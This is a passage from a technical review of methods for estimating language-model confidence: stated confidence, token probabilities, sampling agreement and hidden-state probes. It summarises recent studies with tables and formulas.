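Changing only the wording appears to matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on eleven models from five families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four test sets and gave the models ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they kept the replies that had the same meaning and measured how much the confidence varied across versions. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stated confidence scored 0.98 on one set and 0.99 on the other three, so it typically varied by one or two percentage points.

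These two studies cannot establish that the response format matters a lot and the wording hardly at all, because clustering of the stated confidences lowers a correlation but raises a robustness score. Suppose a model's stated confidence in each reply were either 90% or 95%, chosen at random with equal odds. The standard deviation would be 2.5 points, which gives a robustness score of about 0.98, but the correlation between two rounds of replies would be zero.

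A useless measure can be perfectly steady, so Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the least common one, allowing for variation among equivalent answers. In their simulation, an ideal measure that always knew which answers were right scored 1 for sensitivity. Stated confidence scored between 0.03 and 0.08, and P(True) between 0.18 and 0.28. It is unsurprising that a measure that hardly changes with the answer also stays steady when the instruction changes.

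The versions quoted above also reword the request for an answer, not the request for a confidence figure. Neither team ran a direct test, which would reword the confidence question, separately change the response format, and calculate the same correlation for both changes in the same models.

### The choice of scale

Large models also cluster their stated confidence on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. In every model, the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of the replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those answers.

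Dai and Wang then changed the scale and kept the rest of the request the same, with the bottom of the scale always meaning "no confidence" and the top "absolute certainty". They measured how well the replies separated right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called meta-d′, which comes from the psychology of perception. It starts from the share $H$ of right answers, and the share $F$ of wrong ones, whose confidence is above some cut-off:

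$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones clear the cut-off, meta-d′ is about 1.4. If equal shares clear it, meta-d′ is zero. The two best-known models had these scores:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 0–10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
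| 0–20 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| 0–50 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

All six models, and a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this comparison, did significantly better with a 0–20 scale than with the usual 0–100 scale on a version of the statistic that adjusts for task difficulty. The gain is modest. If a cut-off were set so that 30% of wrong answers exceeded it, GPT-5.2's improvement from 1.84 to 1.92 would raise the share of right answers exceeding it from about 91% to 92%. The coarsest scales may also do worse partly because Dai and Wang set their own cut-offs at 90% and 95% of the way up the scale, and on a scale from 0 to 10 only a 10 exceeds either one.

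Unusual scales are more revealing. A model that states 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 should state 96 on a scale from 60 to 100 if its reply expresses a position between no confidence and certainty. Models adapted poorly, and their replies stayed crowded near the top and became less informative. They still favoured round numbers on ranges such as 0 to 73 or 14 to 86. A stated percentage therefore partly reflects a preference for particular numbers, like the preference for multiples of five that Terranova and colleagues noticed. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, whose ratings vary in reliability with the number of categories on the scale.

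Very coarse formats can also lose information that a model can give. In a small experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the most common answer was chosen. This was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% when the model used one of three verbal labels, and to 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10. The comparison slightly disadvantages the labels, because a vote with the lowest label still counted a third as much as one with the highest, whereas a vote with a score of 0 didn't count.

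### The surrounding text

In their main study, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with measures taken from inside the model. They used 30 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight tasks had fixed options and covered grammar, paraphrase, reasoning and general knowledge, with at most 200 questions each. On these, they compared a stated score from 0 to 10 with the token score of the chosen option. On two further tasks with free answers, they used semantic entropy, calculated from five samples.

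Base models need worked examples to show them the form of the reply, and each example has to include a confidence score. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together. When an example had a very high score, the models mostly replied with 8, 9 or 10. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations and settled on scores of 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another, as a compromise between accuracy and agreement with the token score. The example scores carry no information about the next question, so a faithful report of confidence would not depend on them.

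The researchers also placed short remarks before the task. Some criticised the model ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some praised it, and others were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate test, they told the model to make its stated confidence reflect the probabilities from its final layer. The table gives averages for three models on the eight tasks.

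| Added text | Stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the token score. The instruction had no significant effect on either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate stated confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. Criticism and praise both raised it, and an irrelevant remark raised it slightly more than criticism did. Most of the effect may come from adding any text at all. The three models were also base models, so chat models may react differently.

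The experiment is still evidence that changes other than format matter. With the format unchanged, the correlation with the token score fell by between a third and a half. The average moved by only two to four percentage points, which would barely change a robustness score like that of Xia and colleagues.

### Whose answer is it?

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using multiple-choice questions with four options. They presented each option separately as the proposed answer, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Each model therefore had to rate some answers as its own even though it would never have chosen them.

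The team measured confidence with P(True), with a percentage, and with seven verbal labels converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
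| Qwen3 (4B) | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Every difference is positive and statistically significant, but the size depends heavily on the response format. For the larger Qwen3 model, the difference was 7 points with P(True) and 46 with verbal labels. The pattern also held for arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and a version of the original questions without listed options, where the average difference ranged from 7.5 points with P(True) to 19.6 with verbal labels.

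The direction of the gap is somewhat surprising, because language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), which should have raised their confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model instead treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. This is a sensible inference in ordinary use, since an answer from a model that is usually right is more likely to be correct than an option picked at random. The experimenters broke this link by planting the answers, so the gap alone does not prove that the models are irrational. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one referring to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

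Only one of the four options is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the format, their average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the model's own turn. Calibration was also worse for answers in the model's turn, with an ECE higher by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for labels. This difference in calibration is weaker evidence than it seems, because three out of every four answers that the models rated were wrong. On such a set, anything that lowers confidence across the board improves calibration, whether or not it helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

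### Familiar wording and correct content

To test what stated confidence responds to, a further experiment kept the apparent author the same and changed the answer. It comes from *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), which is mainly about token scores. Kim and Kang used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and factual questions from four sets. The prompt asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. They filled in the guess in the model's turn and let the model write only the probability. When they filled in the model's own guess, 97% of the stated probabilities stayed the same, so the procedure itself had little effect.

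TriviaQA, one of the question sets, lists several accepted forms of each answer. For example, it might accept both "United Kingdom" and "UK". Kim and Kang compared the main form with the first alternative on the list. The models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence on average, although both forms were correct. The gap was 15.2 points when the two forms differed and disappeared when they were identical. The gap varied widely between models, from 3 points for Llama 3 to 22.5 for Qwen3.5. The main form is also the more familiar one, since it matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

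Whether the answer was correct made less difference. Across all four sets, the models were only 5.6 points more confident in the correct answer than in a plausible wrong answer, which the researchers took from another model's mistakes. They gave the correct answer higher confidence in about a third of the pairs, equal confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%. The models could recognise an absurd answer, though. Their average confidence was 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question, compared with 76% for the plausible wrong answers.

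Comparing the 11.4-point effect of wording with the 5.6-point margin for correctness somewhat exaggerates the role of wording, because the two figures come from different questions. The margin for correctness could be measured only on questions where another model had made a mistake, since those mistakes supplied the plausible wrong answers. These questions were hard, and the models being tested had got only 24% of them right, so they often couldn't be expected to recognise the correct answer. On TriviaQA alone, the margin for correctness was 7.4 points, still smaller than the effect of wording. When Kim and Kang wrote the correct TriviaQA answers in their less familiar form, the plausible wrong answers scored 1.9 points higher than the correct ones.

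One explanation is that stated confidence partly reflects how likely the model was to produce that answer in those words. The models' ratings of their own mistakes fit this. On questions they had got wrong, they rated their own answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one. Kim and Kang did not tell the models who wrote each answer and put every answer in the same place in the conversation, so the models were probably favouring answers they would have given anyway.

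## What do token probabilities and repeated answers measure?

If stated confidence partly reflects how likely a model was to give an answer in particular words, researchers might do better to measure that likelihood directly. Token probabilities measure it for one exact reply, and agreement among repeated answers measures it for all replies with the same meaning. Both methods measure what the model tends to answer, and how well that tendency matches the chance of being correct depends largely on how developers trained the model.

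### From tokens to meanings

Suppose that a reply $a$ to a prompt $x$ has $n$ tokens, including the one that ends the reply, and that $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. The probability of the whole reply is

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If the token probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, so at a temperature of 1 the model would write exactly this reply about 36% of the time. The length-adjusted token score described earlier is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

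$$G(a \mid x) = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities for the same reply is 0.71. This is an average over tokens, not the probability of any event, and it can hide an unlikely word among likely ones. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the key name, has 0.3, the sentence has a probability of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0.88.

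Most answers can also be worded in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning $k$ as the sum over all the replies that express it:

$$P_k = \sum_{a \in k} P(a \mid x)$$

If a model puts 0.36 on "Canberra", 0.30 on "It's Canberra" and 0.14 on "The capital is Canberra", the meaning has a probability of 0.80, more than twice that of the likeliest wording. Nobody can list every possible wording, so researchers draw $N$ replies and count the number $N_k$ with each meaning:

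$$\hat{P}_k = \frac{N_k}{N}, \qquad \text{majority share} = \max_k \hat{P}_k$$

The majority share is the sampling agreement for the most common answer. Putting the shares $\hat{P}_k$ into the formula for semantic entropy also gives an estimate of the entropy. In the example, the true entropy is 0.50 if one other answer has the remaining 0.20, and 0.64 if two other answers share it equally.

An estimate from samples varies by chance. With $N$ samples, the standard error of a share $P_k$ is $\sqrt{P_k(1-P_k)/N}$. For ten samples and a true share of 0.80, this is 0.13, so seven or nine matching replies out of ten would be unremarkable. Fifty samples reduce the error to 0.06. Researchers also have to group the replies by meaning, and they usually use another model to do this. The standard version of semantic entropy groups two replies together if that model classifies each as implying the other,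 so the model's mistakes become errors in the measurement.

Token probabilities and repeated sampling agree closely when they cover the same replies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast events from news articles. When the model answered without writing out any reasoning, the probabilities calculated from its logits had a correlation of 0.98 with how often each answer appeared in repeated samples. The calculation also identified plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples, which is expected because an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time.

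### The same answer after a different prompt

A token score depends on both the answer and the prompt $x$, as all these probabilities are conditional on $x$. Researchers can therefore score an answer after a prompt other than the one that produced it. Studies that vary the prompt usually let the answer change too, which makes it hard to tell whether the new prompt or the new answer changed the score.

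Kim and Kang avoided this problem by keeping each guess, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed. They varied only the text placed before the guess when they calculated its token score (the geometric mean). In one version, that text was the original prompt up to the word "Guess:". In another, it was the bare question followed by "Answer:". They used the same five models, four question sets and prompt as in their test with supplied answers, which gave 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each.

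| Average over 20 combinations | Token score, bare question | Token score, original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the answers | 0.149 | 0.732 | – |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

The same answers were scored as improbable in one context and likely in the other. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. This matters more than the rise in the average because it shows that the context changed which answers scored higher than others, which a general inflation of the scores could not have done.

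The two contexts have nearly equal ECEs but opposite errors. The average token score was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The context that seems better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where accuracy was below 50%.

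Whether stated confidence or the token score looks better can also depend on the context. The measure with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the difference was statistically clear in both contexts. The measure with the better ECE also changed in 8. Changing the context moved the AUROC difference between the two measures by 0.189 on average, while the typical difference after the bare question was 0.145. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve earlier studies and found that some had read the probabilities after a prompt that asked for confidence and others after a prompt that did not. This may help explain why such studies reach different conclusions.

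### Which part of the prompt matters?

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts to the question one at a time. In this version of the test, the model's turn always began with "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | AUROC | Mean token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
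| With the rest of the answer template | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| With the request for a probability | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference to both columns. Asking for a probability left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the average score by seven points. When the model's turn began with "Answer:", this request instead lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709 and barely changed the average. The effect of asking for a probability therefore depends on the rest of the prompt. The short-guess instruction had a larger effect in both versions.

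A likely reason is that the instruction stops probability from being split among different wordings of the same answer. After a bare question, a chat model may begin with "The capital of Australia is", which leaves little probability for the bare word "Canberra" even if the model is confident of the answer. An instruction to write only the guess moves that probability to the short form. Kim and Kang didn't test this explanation, but their multiple-choice experiment fits it. When every prompt asked for a single-letter answer, the change of context moved the ECE difference between the two measures by less than 0.06 in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.5, the difference still moved by 0.15 and 0.34, so wording cannot be the whole explanation.

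The way the models choose answers also affects the token scores. Kim and Kang had them take the most likely token at every step, which favours answers that score well after the prompt in use. To measure this effect, they collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked for a short guess but no probability. The two sets had almost the same average score after the bare question, but after the prompt that asked for confidence, the first set, which that prompt had produced, scored 0.187 higher. Token scores for the second set were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones after the prompt that had produced it, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 after the prompt that asked for confidence and 0.573 after the bare question.

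The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the original prompt improved the AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, many of the base models' replies were unusable.

These token scores are all accurate readings, because the model does assign different probabilities to the same words after different prompts. But the model might rarely have given the same answer to the bare question, so a score read after the bare question is a poor guide to its confidence in the answer it did give. A correction learned in one context also works poorly in the other. Kim and Kang fitted curves that converted token scores into chances of being correct. Using a curve fitted in the wrong context instead of the right one raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, depending on the type of curve and the context it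 came from.

### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

There is a good reason to expect a base model's probabilities to match its accuracy. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to a certain type of question, but that this answer is correct only 60% of the time. Treating all other answers as one, the average penalty is

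$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence from 70% to 60% would reduce its average loss to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains.

To make the adjustment, however, the model has to change the probability of its first token, before the wording is fixed. It therefore needs some internal estimate of which answer it is about to give, though not of which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on learned the task easily, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

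They then ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models, including the very small ones, were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

The type of tuning can affect a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, a version trained to imitate good replies, and a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the last was badly calibrated. Imitation training uses the same logarithmic penalty as the original training, while preference training does not reward well-calibrated probabilities. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence for a general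 rule, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

In several experiments, later training narrowed a model's range of replies. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning increasingly concentrated the probabilities of a reply's first token, and the replies became less varied. Most of the narrowing came from examples with high rewards. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that instruction tuning reduced uncertainty about the next token in all 12 combinations of model and task.

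This narrowing is strongest in a model's own replies, which is where researchers usually measure confidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of the next token in five instruction-tuned models. The median was close to zero when the models wrote their own replies, so a single token usually had nearly all the probability. It was much higher when they processed ordinary web text. Within a conversation, entropy was also lower in the model's turn than in the user's.

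Token scores that cluster near 1 still contain some information about whether an answer is correct. When scored after the prompt that had produced them, correct answers from Kim and Kang's models had an average token score of 0.83, and wrong answers averaged 0.66. But a developer who read these scores as chances of being correct would accept too many wrong answers, because a score of 0.66 hardly suggests an error.

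Instruction tuning can narrow the meaning of a model's replies as well as their wording. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories that began "Once upon a time". Semantic entropy was substantially lower after tuning, and among the tuned models it was mostly lower in the larger ones. This shows that repeated replies can agree because of a tendency acquired in training, even when the prompt is open-ended. It is not evidence of overconfidence, because a story has no correct answer.

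If a model usually knew the answer but sometimes gave another, training that narrows its range of answers to the right one makes it more accurate, so its higher confidence score is justified. But training can also raise the probability of wrong answers that the model already favoured, which raises its score without making it more accurate.

### Temperature

Sampling agreement also depends on the temperature. Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis's smaller forecasting model, which has 8 billion parameters, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. They drew ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at every temperature. As the temperature rose, the average share of forecasts that matched the most common one fell steadily from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence stayed at about 50% up to a temperature of about 1.6.

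Measuring confidence by agreement alone would therefore have made the same model look confident at one setting and uncertain at another, though its forecasts were equally good over most of the range. The stability of stated confidence is little reason to prefer it, since it stayed about 13 points too high even as the forecasts increasingly contradicted one another.

A token score usually doesn't follow the user's temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that widely used software, including OpenAI's interface, typically returns probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever setting it uses to draw the tokens. Suppose that a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 each probability is squared and the results rescaled,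 so the model gives the first answer

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = 84\%$$

of the time. The reported token score is still 0.70. The two figures disagree by 14 points because they describe different settings, and neither contains an error.

No single temperature is best for detecting mistakes. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, there were generally fewer questions on which all the replies had the same meaning. This did not consistently improve the AUROC, and the best temperature varied between sets of questions. More variety can reveal a rival answer that the model nearly gave, but it also adds stray replies unrelated to whether the main answer is right.

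Developers can instead choose the temperature from data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compared the usual fixed settings with a temperature fitted on example questions. The fitted temperature consistently improved the calibration and discrimination of confidence in meanings, as well as semantic entropy. Changing the temperature cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, so some of the error in the usual scores must come from how they are extracted from the model.

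### Small samples

Many studies draw only five or ten replies because each one costs money. Wang and Zhang (2026) drew five at a temperature of 1 in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, not its probabilities or hidden states. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 500 questions from each of four datasets.

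Five replies give a coarse measurement. The majority share can take only five values, and semantic entropy only seven, one for each possible combination of group sizes, so many questions get the same score. Small samples also make models look more certain than they are. If an answer has a true probability of 0.80, all five replies give that answer 33% of the time, which makes the measured entropy zero. With ten replies, this happens 11% of the time. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.50, one of them must appear in at least three of the five replies, so the majority share is always at least 0.60 and averages 0.69.

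In Wang and Zhang's tests, the AUROC of the sampling methods generally rose with more replies, while that of methods based on stated confidence fluctuated without rising steadily.

Scores also depend on how a method compares the replies. Semantic entropy, which sorts replies into separate groups, had an average AUROC of 0.761 on the open-ended questions. Four methods that used graded judgements of whether one reply supports or contradicts another scored about 0.78. Wang and Zhang conclude that such judgements work better than measuring how similar two replies are overall, since "1914" and "1915" are similar but incompatible. But the advantage is small, and semantic entropy scored no better than the similarity methods even though it also relies on judgements of this kind. With only five replies, the detail lost by sorting them into strict groups may affect the score as much as the type of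 judgement does.

Tied confidence scores can change which method ranks best. One common test removes the least confident answers step by step and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. When hundreds of answers share one score, the test produces only a few points on the accuracy curve, and the researcher must choose how to join them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that sampling agreement could rank best or worst among the methods they compared, depending on whether they joined the points with steps or straight lines.

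### When agreement is too low

Sampling can also understate confidence, particularly when a model is usually right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in a set correctly. If it answers each question five times, the right answer makes up 90% of the replies on average, but it is the most common answer more than 99% of the time. The 90% share accurately estimates how often a single reply is right, but underestimates how often the most common answer is right.

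Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in base models that reasoned step by step through school arithmetic. The most common final answer was almost always right, but its lead over the others was often small, so the models looked underconfident. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Under the researchers' theory, this difference arises because a model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school arithmetic, but they were overconfident on harder problems.

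Wang and Zhang suggest a similar downward bias in a method that combines sampling with stated confidence. They asked for an answer and a confidence figure five times, grouped the answers by meaning, and averaged the figures. This improved calibration on most question sets. The main exception was a set of questions about conversations, on which GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time. With one way of asking, the ECE on that set rose from 0.010 for a single stated figure to 0.108 for the combined one. Wang and Zhang tentatively suggest that even a few inconsistent replies noticeably lower the combined figure when a high one would be justified. They did not test this separately, and it concerns averaged statements of confidence, so it is not direct evidence that plain sampling agreement is biased. The arithmetic above shows that plain agreement can err in the same direction.

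### Consistent but wrong

More samples bring the majority share closer to the model's own probability for an answer, but not closer to the truth if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *HACK* (2025) reports that language models produce some false answers with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy. In Mistral models, such answers were more common at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The paper treats this as further proof that the problem doesn't depend on the temperature, but a lower temperature makes any set of replies more alike, so the cases at a temperature of 1 are better evidence.

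Giving a model time to reason may not help. Sarfati and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter model's immediate forecasts with its forecasts after reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. When the immediate forecast was wrong, the model corrected it only 4% of the time and became more committed to the same wrong answer 72% of the time, partly because it usually gave the correct answer no noticeable probability. On such questions, a high token score and unanimous replies can both accurately indicate which answer the model will give, even though that answer is wrong.

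## What does a linear probe on hidden states measure?

Researchers can train a linear probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, so the probe can in principle detect an error that a model makes consistently, unlike a token score or a set of repeated answers. But the probe's output then depends on those marks as well as on the model, which makes it hard to interpret as the model's own confidence.

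### How researchers build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions are correct. The researcher puts each question in a prompt, runs the model, and copies a hidden state. Every token has its own hidden state at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which to use. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt reflects the model's state before it answers. Those at the answer tokens also reflect what the model wrote, and researchers often average them.

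The researcher then gives each vector $h_i$ a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After rescaling the numbers in the vectors to a common range, the researcher finds the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln s_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad s_i=\sigma(v\cdot h_i+b)$$

This is logistic regression. The sum penalises confident mistakes. An output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. The last term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. Some researchers instead use ridge regression, which has the same penalty on the weights but measures error as the squared difference between the output and the label.

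The penalty matters because hidden states contain many numbers and researchers have few labelled questions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested models whose hidden states each contain between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. A linear formula with more weights than training questions can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Tran's probe, trained on about 200 questions, ranked every right answer above every wrong one on those questions (an AUROC of 1.000) but reached only 0.848 on new ones. A fair test therefore needs new questions, and different versions of one question should not appear in both the training and the test set. The researcher should also choose the layer using a separate set of questions, because the best of thirty layers will look good partly by luck.

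Copying a hidden state doesn't alter the model's computation, so a probe causes no reactivity, but the prompt might. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a forecasting model whose prompt contained a request for a probability and an explanation, with a formula, of how a scoring rule would reward the answer. A different prompt might have produced different hidden states.

### Clues in the question and the prompt

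A probe can succeed without detecting anything like uncertainty if the wording of a question predicts the label. To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes at 21 depths in each model and recorded where the AUROC first reached 0.65 and stayed there at the next depth. The probes predicted variation among sampled answers, not correctness. On average, the AUROC met this threshold 7% of the way through the layers for factual recall and 28% for reasoning.

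The probe's success in early layers may reflect the wording of the question rather than whether the model can recall the fact. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier that saw only the words of the question, with more weight on rare words (a method called TF-IDF). In 9 of the 11 combinations of model and recall tier, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. If questions about film directors draw more varied answers than questions about capitals, for example, a classifier can use the word "director" to predict more varied answers. The early layers may still contain information about the model's uncertainty, but the probe's success there is not evidence of it.

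The probe did better at deeper layers. At its best layer, it beat the word classifier in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. However, Ghosh and colleagues included a combination only if the probe beat the classifier at some layer, and picking the best of 21 layers also favours the probe. On reasoning questions, the probe was ahead in 9 of 13 combinations as soon as it became informative, so wording explains less there.

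A similar comparison in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that the value of hidden states depends on what the probe predicts. In predicting whether an answer was correct, hidden states added about three percentage points or less to the best prediction from the prompt alone, which is within the noise. In predicting whether a model would decline to answer or make something up, they added 7.4 points over a word classifier. The model's computation determines whether it declines, so its late hidden states must contain information about that outcome, whereas correctness also depends on facts that the model may not have.

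The wording of a request doesn't explain every probe's success. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes for one Llama model were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two strong text classifiers. These probes did not measure confidence, but the result shows that hidden states can contain information that such classifiers can't extract from the text.

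The prompt used to collect the hidden states can also shape the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Each probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, calculated by subtracting the average hidden state for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test. Noël wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.9995 for two directions built with the same wording but different tasks, and 0.37 when the wordings differed.

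The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. Adding more tasks with the same wording would not fix this. Researchers use the same method to find directions for truth, so one prompt may be too few there as well, although Noël's figures concern a different concept.

### Calibration learned from the labels

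The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues is strong evidence that a probe can be useful. They trained probes to predict whether forecasts by Eternis's 8-billion-parameter model would prove correct. Unlike a plain linear probe, the one they chose computes features from each token's hidden state and multiplies pairs of them. It then averages the products over all the tokens and applies a linear formula to the averages, so it can respond to features that tend to occur together.

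They also trained probes on two general models from the company Zhipu AI, and tested the Eternis probe on questions from two other news sources.

| Model and questions | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis, main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test set | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test set | 0.102 | 0.255 |

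The probe was better calibrated every time, but its error more than tripled on the Al Jazeera questions. Sarfati and colleagues also appear to have chosen the probe's type and layer using the same main test questions that gave the figure of 0.044, which favours the probe. They avoided this bias with the GLM models by making those choices on separate questions.

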